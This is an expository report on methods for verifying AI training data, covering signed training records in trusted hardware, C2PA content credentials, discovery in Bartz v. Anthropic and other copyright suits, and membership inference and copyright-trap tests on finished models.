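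Suppose the hashes of A, B, C and D, the four documents in the hash tree, were 2, 3, 5 and 7. Their product is 210 in any order. If the program also trained on the undeclared novel E, with a hash of 11, the product would be 2,310. (Real hashes are enormous numbers, and the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime.)

Unlike with the hash tree, the program that trains the model also keeps the record, so the developer can't train on E without recording it. Writing a program that skips E when hashing would change the hash from the first step. The record covers every training step, so hiding one page is as hard as hiding a million.

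As with zero-knowledge proofs, the starting weights could still have been trained on undeclared data, so the verifier needs a chain of reports that leads back to random weights. In principle, the chain could include reinforcement learning, because a program can hash the data while generating it. Chantasantitam and colleagues tested only pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Whom the verifier has to trust

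The verifier doesn't have to trust the developer's operating system or the people who administer its servers. She does have to trust:

- the chip makers, here Intel and NVIDIA
- whoever wrote or reviewed the training program
- whoever has physical access to the machines
- whoever vouches for the data

Outsiders can't tell whether a chip maker has certified a key that isn't inside a real chip. A maker caught doing this would lose a lot of business, which is a good reason to trust it in most disputes. But a government that suspects American companies of helping one another might not accept Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures on an American developer's training run. Honest makers' products also have flaws. Intel's reports include the version number of the security software, so a verifier can reject reports from versions with known flaws.

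The program's hash shows which program ran, but someone still has to read the program to know what it does. For example, if a developer claims to have trained with a privacy-protecting technique, a signed report can confirm that the code ran but not that it implements the technique correctly.

AICert, an earlier prototype by Aguirre and Millet, also depends on the cloud company. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record hashes of the system software as the machine starts. AICert adds hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and it works with ordinary graphics chips. But it runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud and uses a virtual version of the security chip, which is only as trustworthy as the cloud company's software.

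Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could use AICert to confirm that fine-tuning involved no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. This claim is too strong, because a hash can confirm only that the data matches data someone else has examined. They do acknowledge that AICert covers only fine-tuning on data that is publicly available online, that nobody outside the project had audited it, and that it can't detect poisoned datasets. They give no figures for model size or slowdown.

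### "At least 30 percent of the records are from women"

Suppose a company trains a medical model on 24,000 patient records and claims that at least 30 percent are from women. A regulator wants to check the claim, but privacy law prevents the company from handing over the records.

Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, looked for a way to do this without special hardware, which they considered hard to deploy. They tried to infer the share of women in the training data from the finished model. The verifier trains 1,000 small models on data with different shares of women, then trains a classifier to recognise the share from a model's weights. On American census data, they tested claims that the share was about 30 percent (between 20 and 40). When they set the test to accept at most 5 percent of false claims, it accepted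 only 23 percent of true ones.

Duddu and colleagues also tried an exact method, in which two independent servers each receive a scrambled half of the data that is meaningless alone. Together, the servers calculate the share and repeat the training. This makes no errors if the servers don't collude, but even for small models the training took 18 to 35 minutes and at least 229 gigabytes of traffic. They suggest using the less demanding test first and the exact method only for developers who fail it.

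Counting the records inside a trusted execution environment is much simpler. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use two protected programs:

- The first counts the women in the dataset and signs the result, say 7,800 of 24,000 or 32.5 percent, together with the dataset's hash.
- The second trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights.

The regulator checks that both reports contain the same dataset hash and that the other hash matches the company's model. She then knows, without seeing any records, that the company trained this model on a dataset in which 32.5 percent of the records are marked as women's.

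With about 24,000 census records, the count took 4 milliseconds, and the hashing and signing took 36. Duddu and colleagues also trained six models, which had between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights and were 78 to 86 percent accurate at tasks such as judging whether a film review was positive. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32 percent to the training time, but the baseline was training that already ran inside a protected processor without a graphics chip, which is very slow. Training the larger film review model, which has fewer than 2 million weights, took 59 hours.

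The result still depends on the labels. Suppose only 2,000 of 10,000 patients are women, and the company changes the entry for 1,000 of the men. The program will correctly count 3,000 records marked "female", and the processor will sign a report of 30 percent. No program can reliably detect the false entries, and they won't make the model worse if the training program ignores that column. The company could also count each hospital visit as a record, so that a woman with ten visits counts ten times. The regulator can prevent this second kind of cheating by reading the counting program and insisting that it count patients.

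Duddu and colleagues rely on certificates from outsiders for this. A hospital could sign each record before giving it to the company, and the program could count only records with a valid signature. The company would then need the hospital's help to cheat. Publishers could sign licensed books in the same way, but this wouldn't stop the company from scanning a different book and labelling it as the company's own work.

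### Larger models and more machines

Chantasantitam and colleagues showed that the method works for language models. Hashing each record as the program read it from disk lengthened a GPT-2 training run from 401 to 425 minutes. The hashing took only a few seconds when the whole dataset fitted into protected memory. Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion weights took at most about 2 percent longer.

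Tasks that need little computation slow down more. Calculating a statistic about the dataset, such as the distribution of word lengths, took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the data was on disk, but a developer would have to do this only once per dataset.

These figures exclude the slowdown from the protected mode itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that slowdown on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Training models with 41 billion and about 43 billion weights took 10 to 13 percent longer in protected mode, or 24 percent longer with the lower-precision arithmetic that some developers use to save time. The calculations ran at their usual speed, and the delay came from encrypting the traffic between the chips. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, and they did not test security.

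The slowdown from protected mode seems to have shrunk a lot. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that protected mode on four chips made each training step 8.7 times slower on average. For GPT-2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, each step was almost 42 times slower before tuning and three times slower after. The two studies used different models and divided the work differently, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the newer chips helped.

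Training across many machines is still a problem. On the B200 system, protected mode blocks graphics chips from sending data directly to the network, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this adds. NVIDIA has since extended protection to a whole rack of 72 graphics chips with its Vera Rubin system, now in full production, and promises almost the same speed as without encryption. A cluster of 100,000 chips would still need about 1,400 such racks. The programme of CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, lists an NVIDIA talk on a solution for several machines and the challenge of checking dozens of chips as one system.

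A verifier can easily combine the hashes by multiplying the products from all the machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave the harder question of what to do if some machines are corrupted to future work. Nobody seems to have published a hardware-signed record of a training run anywhere near the size of a leading model's.

Another option is to train on ordinary chips and use protected hardware only for checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a secret model. The company publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run. Afterwards, the customer picks a small block of the work, for example four layers of the model over three training steps, and a protected processor repeats it. The customer learns whether the results match, but never sees the weights. In *Towards TEE-Certified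 DP* (2026), a protected processor also rechecks random samples of the work that ordinary graphics chips do.

The secrecy is an advantage over ordinary retraining checks, but this check is no less likely to miss a small addition. In Jin and colleagues' design, the customer supplies the fine-tuning data, so the check shows whether the company used that data as agreed, but not what the original model was trained on.

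### When the developer owns the machines

Researchers with physical access to the machines have extracted secrets from the protected hardware of both Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, this also undermines the reports from NVIDIA's graphics chips. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, meaning that its products aren't designed to stop them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans for a fix, and adds that there was no evidence of anyone using the attack outside research.

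The makers' position is reasonable for most of their customers. A bank that rents servers wants to protect its data from the cloud company's software and from other tenants. The cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from tampering with its own hardware.

A verifier of training data has to guard against the developer, and large developers often own the building that houses the hardware. A developer that extracted a signing key could sign a report for a dataset it never used, and the report would pass all the verifier's checks. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues point out in *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that a report identifies the software but not where it ran. A developer could therefore produce the report on one machine and do the real training elsewhere.

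Rezabek and colleagues built a system for Intel processors on Google Cloud that adds a second signature, from the company that runs the data centre. Each server has a separate security chip, certified by that company, which signs a record of the machine's state. The design ties this record to Intel's report, so the verifier can tell that both came from the same machine. A developer that rents its machines would then need the data centre company's help to tamper with them. If the second signature proved worthless, the verifier would still have Intel's.

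Rezabek and colleagues assume that a data centre company would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by cheating. This assumption is less convincing when the company has invested in the developer, as some cloud companies have, and it fails when the two are the same company. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so a second signature from Google as the data centre operator would add nothing to a claim about Gemini's training data.

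In that case, a regulator could put its own seals on the server cabinets and inspect them without warning. It could also have an independent data centre retrain a few randomly chosen segments of the run. Retraining would almost certainly expose a wholly false record, even one signed with a stolen key, because training on an invented dataset wouldn't produce the real weights. It probably wouldn't expose a record that omitted a single novel.

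## Content Credentials: signed histories for individual files

A photographer or publisher can sign a file before any AI developer obtains it. This could help with labelling, the link between data and customer that neither a proof of training nor a trusted processor can check. The best-known standard for signing media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The coalition calls a file's signed history a Content Credential. Its main aim is to help people recognise altered and AI-made media, but it has also published guidance for training data.

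### Inside a credential

A camera or editing program that supports the standard attaches a signed record, called the manifest, to each file. The C2PA technical specification (2026) divides the manifest into assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are individual statements, for example that a certain camera took the photo or that someone cropped it. One assertion contains a hash of the image. The claim lists the assertions, and the signature covers the claim.

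To check a credential, software hashes the image again, compares the result with the hash in the manifest and verifies the signature. It also reads the signer's certificate, in which an issuer confirms who holds the signing key, and looks for that issuer on C2PA's trust list. The signer is often the maker of the camera or program, not the photographer.

The manifest also lists source files, called ingredients. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), which follows the current version 2.4, describes three kinds: the file that someone edited, a part that someone pasted in, and an input to an AI model. Each ingredient can have its own manifest, so a reader can follow the history back several steps. If an ingredient has none, the checking software records its origin as unknown but doesn't reject the file.

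C2PA's principles rule out judging whether the information in a manifest is "good" or "bad". A valid credential means that the manifest's statements belong to this file and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but they may have been false from the start.

### One photograph's route to a training set

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and it ends up in a developer's collection of scraped images:

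| Step | What happens to the history |
|---|---|
| The camera takes the picture | The camera signs the first manifest |
| The photographer crops it in software that supports C2PA | The software signs a second manifest and lists the original as an ingredient |
| A newspaper's website makes a smaller copy | The website usually drops both manifests |
| The developer's crawler saves the smaller copy | The crawler finds no history to save |
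| The developer resizes the image for training | This would remove any manifest that had survived, unless the developer stored it separately |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials. Sometimes only one version of an image on a web page loses them. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), a blog post by a self-described fan of the standard, shows a photo whose small version has no credential but whose larger version, opened with a click, has one. A crawler could keep or lose the history depending on which version it saves.

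The standard offers a way to recover a lost history. The photographer's software can store the manifest in an online repository and link it to the picture through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that stays similar after resizing. Anyone with a stripped copy can then search for the manifest. Fingerprints are not unique, however, so a search for one photo of the flood might return the history of a similar photo taken by someone standing beside the photographer.

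The signed history is much more likely to survive if a photo agency licenses the picture directly to the developer, because the agency can deliver the original file.

### How many files have credentials

Every month, IPTC, a standards body for the news media, checks the main photographs of recent articles from hundreds of publishers. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) reports that about 40 of 7,350 images (0.54 percent) had C2PA credentials on 1 November. The share was 0.09 percent in May, but IPTC covered fewer publishers then.

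Few of these credentials seem to come from cameras. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists who signed the 15 it found in July. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four (all on its own website), Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker appears on the list, though Adobe's signatures could cover edited camera photos. One of the 15 images had changed after signing, and another had an expired certificate.

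A Japanese company, Uravation, found a higher share among images that people submitted to its AI image checker. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026) reports that 5.8 percent of 31,734 checks involved an image with C2PA data. People chose which images to submit, so the figure is weak evidence about the web as a whole.

These counts don't measure how often platforms remove credentials, because a stripped photo looks the same as one that never had any. Indirect evidence suggests that removal is common. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that 89.3 percent of news images in September had no embedded metadata, not even the ordinary kind that photographers and agencies have used for decades.

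In March 2026, the online publication Indicator tested how platforms label AI-generated images and videos. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all those from OpenAI's models as AI-generated, but that Pinterest missed the credentials on Google's and Instagram seemed not to read C2PA data at all. The test doesn't show whether credentials survive in the copies that crawlers download, because a platform can read a credential and show a label but still remove the credential from those copies. Researchers could measure this by uploading one signed photo to every platform and downloading it again.

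### Permission to train

Creators can permit or refuse AI training in a signed statement added to the manifest. The statement covers four uses: data mining, training generative models, training other models, and giving the file to a finished model as input. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* lets the creator mark a use as allowed, not allowed or constrained. C2PA defined an earlier version of these statements, which the working group now maintains separately. The Content Authenticity Initiative's guide for programmers, *Writing assertions and actions*, confirms that the group's statements have replaced C2PA's.

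It is unclear whether any large AI developer reads or records these statements when it collects data. The EU's summary form has developers describe how they respect opt-outs, so one that reads or records these statements could say so there.

Even a developer that honors refusals would rarely find one inside a file. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown*, from a check in mid-2026, lists an older metadata field for data mining preferences in only 46 of 6,766 news photos (0.7 percent). When a website strips a photo's metadata, it also removes any refusal stored there, so a developer that scraped the stripped copy could truthfully report finding no refusal in the file. Rights holders who want developers to notice a refusal therefore also need to state it elsewhere, such as on the website itself.

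AI companies may find the statements useful themselves. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests that a developer could use one to forbid others from training on its model's output.

### What credentials could add to an attestation

Suppose a developer states that it trained an image generator on a million photos from a news agency, and shows a regulator the original files with their credentials. The regulator could learn several things without having to trust the developer:

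- **Origin.** The agency's signature connects each photo to the agency. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reports that IPTC keeps a list of certificates that belong to real news organisations, so a forger can't simply invent a newspaper.
- **Date.** The manifest can record when the camera took the photo and when someone edited it.
- **Licence.** The metadata can name the licensor and the terms of use, and the creator may have permitted training.
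- **AI generation.** An AI tool can mark its output as synthetic and name the model, which a developer may have to report on the EU's form.

The AI mark may be the most useful, because judging images by appearance works poorly. In Uravation's data, the checker's appearance-based AI score was high for only 39.9 percent of the images whose own records marked them as AI-made. A developer that wants to keep AI-made pictures out of its training data could catch many more by reading credentials, if they are still attached.

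A stolen copy of a signed photo has the same valid signature as a licensed copy, so the signature can't prove that a developer has a licence. To prove the licence, the agency would have to sign a separate document that names the developer and lists the hashes of the files the developer may use.

The date and location in a signed file can also sometimes be changed without detection. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard. They replaced the trusted timestamp on a signed image, and checking tools displayed the new date without a warning. They also changed the location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, because the phone had left that part of the file unprotected.

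Golaszewski and colleagues describe how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers tested the image months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

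A manifest can be validly signed and still contain a false claim. Someone could download the stripped copy of the flood photo, open it in approved software and sign a new manifest that permits AI training. As with Safe Chain's invented first sales, everything after the false entry could be accurate. An attentive regulator would notice that the history begins with a file of unknown origin, but this wouldn't distinguish it from most honest edits, whose histories begin the same way.

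Credentials also don't record which files a model was trained on. A developer could show the regulator a million signed photos and never use them, or use them together with ten million pirated ones. The signatures would be valid either way.

### Medicine packs and copied files

Cancelling a code works for a medicine pack because the pack is a single object. A photo can exist in a million copies, each with the same valid credential, so a register couldn't treat a second use as suspicious.

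A pharmacist would also notice a pack with no code, but news photos often have no credential. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that removing credentials will stay easy and safe unless people treat missing ones as suspicious, and that this suspicion makes sense only if nearly all content has credentials. If every fake photo and 99.46 percent of genuine ones lack a credential, a missing credential raises the odds that a photo is fake by only half a percent. If 95 percent of genuine photos had credentials, a missing one would multiply those odds by 20.

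A regulator can learn a little more from a whole collection than from one photo. At the November rate, a million scraped news photos should include about 5,400 with credentials. If a developer's collection had none, the regulator could ask why, though routinely resizing images when saving them would be a good explanation.

### Signed datasets

C2PA's guidance applies the same method to whole datasets. The developer signs a manifest that lists the address and hash of every training file. For a billion images, the hashes would take 32 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with the images. The model gets its own manifest, with the dataset as an ingredient. A fine-tuned model's manifest lists the original model and the fine-tuning data, and a checkpoint's manifest lists the previous checkpoint and the training data.

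In principle, someone could start with an AI-made picture and follow the manifests back to the model, the dataset and the photographer at the flood. In a 2026 paper, C2PA describes this as a "verifiable, hash-bound association" between the picture and the training data. That is too strong, because the hashes, like the root of the hash tree, only fix which dataset the developer named. They can't show that the developer trained the model on it or that it includes all the training data.

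The guidance addresses a different threat, an outsider who secretly alters a dataset or model to plant a backdoor. Signed manifests work well against this because the developer is honest and wants tampering to be detected. They also help users confirm that a model they downloaded is the one the developer released.

There is little evidence of adoption. The guidance's worked example contains just three videos, one each for training, testing and evaluation. Lib.rs' *Atlas C2PA Library* (2025) describes free software for signing datasets and models. The software had three releases between June and August 2025, and Lib.rs lists one other program that uses it.

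### Will signing become normal?

Companies are increasingly committing to Content Credentials. C2PA (2026) counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, and C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. IPTC reports that a Japanese broadcaster has used the standard in production for a year and that Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism. New laws in California and elsewhere will push platforms to show when AI made a picture. These are good reasons to expect more signed files, especially from AI tools, but the number of members does not measure how many files keep their credentials online.

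Publishers can preserve metadata if they want to. According to IPTC, credit information appeared on none of *USA Today*'s images in a 2019 study, but on 95 percent of its main photos in the latest comparison. Few others are following. Across four of IPTC's checks in 2026, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, while eighteen went from some to none.

Critics also doubt that the industry is focusing on the right files. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) complained that supporters had put their effort into labelling AI images and had basically stopped getting credentials onto new photographs. The list of signers that IPTC found a year later fits this complaint. If so, developers checking training data could identify more of the AI-made pictures but would learn little about who made the rest.

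Sources also disagree about how much the coalition's certification of products is worth. Kaptur calls its requirements stringent and reports that since 2026 only certified products can produce signatures that count as trusted. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on what companies report about themselves and doesn't examine their source code. Both can be right, since strict requirements don't help much if nobody tests whether products meet them. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 adopted some of their suggestions, but they found that version 2.4 addressed none of their concerns.

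Old credentials may also stop working. C2PA intends a properly timestamped manifest to remain valid indefinitely, but Golaszewski and colleagues found an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Copyright suits over training data can start years after a developer collects it, so a developer that wants to rely on credentials should also keep a record of the checks it made at the time.

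Some people have good reasons not to sign their files. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) relays a concern from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker who gives her name when she installs C2PA software might later want to pass footage to reporters anonymously, and the credential could identify her. If platforms treated unsigned files as suspicious, leaving off the credential to protect herself would make her footage less credible.

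Licensing deals avoid much of this difficulty. A developer that buys photos from an agency can require signed originals in the contract and store the manifests before resizing the images. This works even if social media platforms keep stripping metadata, and the developer could still show the agency's signature to a regulator who asked for it.

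## Audits after training: court inspection and tests on the finished model

After training, an auditor can examine the developer's files and the finished model. In the United States, people who sue a developer can obtain the files through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant records. Neither California's disclosure law nor the EU's summary form gives them that right. The finished model is often easier to access than the files, but tests on it are much less conclusive.

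### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024, the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. Ten months later, Judge William Alsup set out where the company's books had come from, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025):

| Source | When Anthropic obtained it | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Books3, a pirated collection | Early 2021 | 196,640 |
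| Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library | June 2021 | At least 5 million |
| Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), another pirate library | July 2022 | At least 2 million |
| Printed books that Anthropic bought and had scanned | From 2024 | Millions |

Anthropic put all of these in a central library that it meant to keep forever. Its engineers copied parts of all four sources into "data mixes" and trained models on different mixes to see which books helped most.

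Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were both fair use, which needs no permission under American copyright law. He ruled that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use. The rest of the case was therefore about what Anthropic had downloaded, and the authors never had to prove which books went into which model.

When the authors suing Anthropic asked what copies it had made, the company answered that it could not count them all, and that questions about anything beyond its commercially released models were too broad. It handed over a spreadsheet showing what various data mixes contained, but took it back in April 2025. Because Anthropic had asked for the ruling on fair use and had to prove its case, Judge Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against it. Someone who reads a vague public summary has no similar way to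 hold its gaps against the company.

In *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, say Anthropic resisted their questions and revealed two big pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, only shortly before the deadlines for the main motions. The lawyers were asking the court to approve their settlement, so they had reason to stress how hard they had worked. But the two libraries supplied about 97 percent of the pirated copies, and Anthropic's public summary under California law still doesn't mention them.

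The lawyers eventually received more than 2 million pages and hundreds of gigabytes of internal messages and other company files. The two sides questioned witnesses in 20 depositions, and the lawyers also demanded records from outsiders, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and the people behind two of the pirated collections. They could then check the company's statements against records it didn't control, as FDA could with AbbVie's sales records.

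### From seven million copies to 482,460 works

Anthropic objected that working out which books it had downloaded, and who owned them, would be a nightmare. Alsup disagreed in the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), explaining that Anthropic had already been identifying the books for its own purposes, just as Pure Indulgence needed its treatment charts for its own work. Anthropic had to find duplicates because they made its models memorise text and perform worse. It also wanted to stop Claude from reciting books, and to know which ones to buy when it gave up pirated copies. Before downloading from PiLiMi, its engineers had compared the seven million copies there with their LibGen collection and taken only the two million they lacked.

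To compile the list of works for the settlement, the lawyers and their experts had to match several kinds of data:

1. They collected the books' standard numbers, such as ISBNs. The settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, explains that these came mostly from the text of the downloaded files, the pirate libraries' catalogues and copyright registrations.
2. They matched the numbers to registrations at the U.S. Copyright Office, which name the owners.
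3. They removed duplicates and books whose owners had registered them too late or not at all.

Software can find copies of a book by extracting the text from each file, dividing it into passages and hashing each passage, so that two versions of the same novel share most of their hashes. A hash of the whole file isn't much use, because converting an ebook to another format changes it. Experts on both sides used methods like passage hashing to find the three authors' books.

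Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies, but the final list has only 482,460 works. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that many of the rest were duplicates, foreign editions or books without a timely registration. The list is therefore a poor record of everything Anthropic downloaded, though it may reliably show which books qualified.

The lawyers offer some evidence for this. The settlement price covered up to 500,000 works, so Anthropic could have added about 17,500 more at no extra cost and protected itself from claims over them, but it added none. That is a fairly good argument, but several authors objected that their books were missing. The court overruled their objections because owners of unlisted books can still sue.

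Nobody tested the list at trial either. According to the court's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025), the two sides agreed to treat every listed work as qualifying, but only for the settlement. The court also noted that Anthropic used only some of the pirated books for training. An author who finds her novel on the list therefore knows that Anthropic downloaded it, but not whether any model was trained on it.

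### The money, and one unverified statement

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By then, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that she cut the lawyers' fees to $101.5 million. It also reports that several appeals followed in August and that about 100 authors and publishers who had left the settlement are suing separately. According to Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they have started to arrive, at $2,203.56 per work.

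As an audit, the case was expensive but not unreasonably so. The lawyers valued their time, including time they still expected to spend, at $27 million, or about $56 per listed work. But much of that time went on legal arguments and helping authors file claims.

In the settlement, Anthropic also states that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Martínez-Olguín quotes this as the company's representation, not as her own finding. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on parts of both libraries, but both statements can be true if the company never released those models commercially.

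The wording doesn't cover Books3. It would also still be true if Anthropic had trained a released model on text generated by an unreleased model that was trained on the pirated books. These rulings contain no evidence that Anthropic did this, but a careful auditor would ask whether it had.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files once the case and any duties to preserve evidence have ended. Authors understandably want this, but it will make the statement harder to check later. Keeping hashes of the passages would leave a way to check it without the books.

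### Searching OpenAI's data under supervision

The *New York Times* and the *Daily News* sued OpenAI for training on their articles. OpenAI set up two virtual machines, or separate computing environments, where the newspapers' experts could search its training data. In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the beginning of the month.

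On 14 November, according to the letter, OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used. The newspapers lost about a week's work. The lawyers wrote that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI replied that the newspapers had asked for the settings change that caused the problem, and that probably no files had been lost.

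Whoever was right, the newspapers were auditing OpenAI on machines that OpenAI ran. The newspapers' lawyers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data. It probably was, but if OpenAI did the search, the newspapers would have to trust its answer.

Book authors suing OpenAI accepted tighter conditions in 2024. Their representatives could inspect training data at the company's San Francisco office, in a secured room on a computer without internet access. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones outside, and they couldn't copy training data into their notes.

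Conditions like these also prevent one plaintiff's findings from reaching the next plaintiff. In a separate case brought by music publishers, Anthropic argued that the text it had taken from LibGen and PiLiMi should stay restricted to the lawyers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers are pursuing 'Bartz II' in discovery dispute* (2025). The publishers answered that a company can't use confidentiality rules to shield pirated copies.

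A court order can't help much if the data no longer exists. OpenAI deleted two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, in 2022, and authors were still arguing in court in 2025 about why it did so.

### Does the model recognise the text?

Most people who suspect that a developer trained a model on their work can't afford a lawsuit, so researchers have looked for ways to find out by testing the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Multiplying the probabilities of the words that actually appear in a passage gives the passage's likelihood, and training on the passage raises that likelihood. A membership inference test uses the likelihood to guess whether the passage was in the training data.

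A high likelihood alone proves little. Any decent model will find "Once upon a time there was a" easy to continue, whether or not it trained on a particular fairy tale. The test has to compare two explanations for the score:

```
likelihood ratio = chance of this score if the text was in training
                   ÷ chance of this score if it was not
```

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022), Carlini, Chien and colleagues train many similar models, some with a given text and some without, to estimate how likely a particular score on that text is in each case. Suppose 6 percent of the models trained on the text give it a score like the one from the developer's model, and only 2 percent of the others do. That score is then three times as likely if the developer used the text, which is evidence of use but far from proof.

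The false-positive rate is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, a newspaper that tested 100,000 articles would get about 1,000 flags even if the developer had used none of them. To measure the rate, the newspaper needs comparable articles that it knows the developer didn't use.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five such tests on the Pythia models in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They could check the results because Pythia's training data is public. For most kinds of text, the tests did barely better than chance. The models were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, most of them only once or twice, so each text had little effect on them. Many of the texts outside the training data also shared phrases with texts inside it, which made the two harder to tell apart.

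Choi and colleagues' memorisation score worked well on the same family of models, but they could score each text at a checkpoint saved just after the model had learned it, before the effect faded.

Some earlier results looked much better. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) tested a method on Wikipedia pages about events before and after the models' training, and the method told the two groups apart fairly often. But a page about an event in 2023 differs from older pages in obvious ways, such as the date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that simple methods could do better on this and other popular test sets using only the texts, without the model. A good score on those sets is therefore not evidence that a test can detect what a model was trained on.

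The strongest attempt so far is probably *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025). They applied the likelihood ratio test properly, training many comparison models with up to a billion weights. In realistic conditions, when the test compared a text from the training data with one from outside it, it gave the training text the higher score less than 70 percent of the time. Many verdicts on individual texts varied so much from one training run to the next that they were no better than coin tosses.

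An outsider couldn't do even this for a leading model, because training a single comparison model might cost $100 million. This is why Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that these tests can't prove a text was used in training. An accuser can instead compare the text with similar ones, but then has to show that they really are similar.

### Evidence that avoids the problem

Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept two other kinds of evidence. One is getting the model to reproduce a long passage. To have an even chance of producing a particular 50-token passage exactly, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 percent on average (0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5). Probabilities that high are hard to explain unless the model saw the passage or something that quoted it.

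Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had memorised the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four* almost entirely, but most of the models they tested had not memorised most of the books. The method works best for famous books that thousands of websites quote, so it helps J.K. Rowling much more than an obscure novelist. It also can't show whether Meta used a pirated file, a bought copy or fan pages.

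The other kind of evidence is a marker that the author plants in advance. Suppose a novelist writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random and hides it on her website. She keeps the other 999 secret. Two years later, she measures how likely a new model rates each of the 1,000. If the model never trained on the planted sentence, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will rank first. The 999 secret sentences show how the model rates sentences it has never seen, so she doesn't need a second model for comparison.

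In practice, one hidden sentence is unlikely to be enough. For *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted markers in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Shorter markers went undetected even after 100 repetitions. Long ones repeated 1,000 times could be detected, but not every time. Developers routinely remove repeated text, so many of those repetitions might never reach the model. Nobody can add a marker to a copy of a book that a developer has already downloaded.

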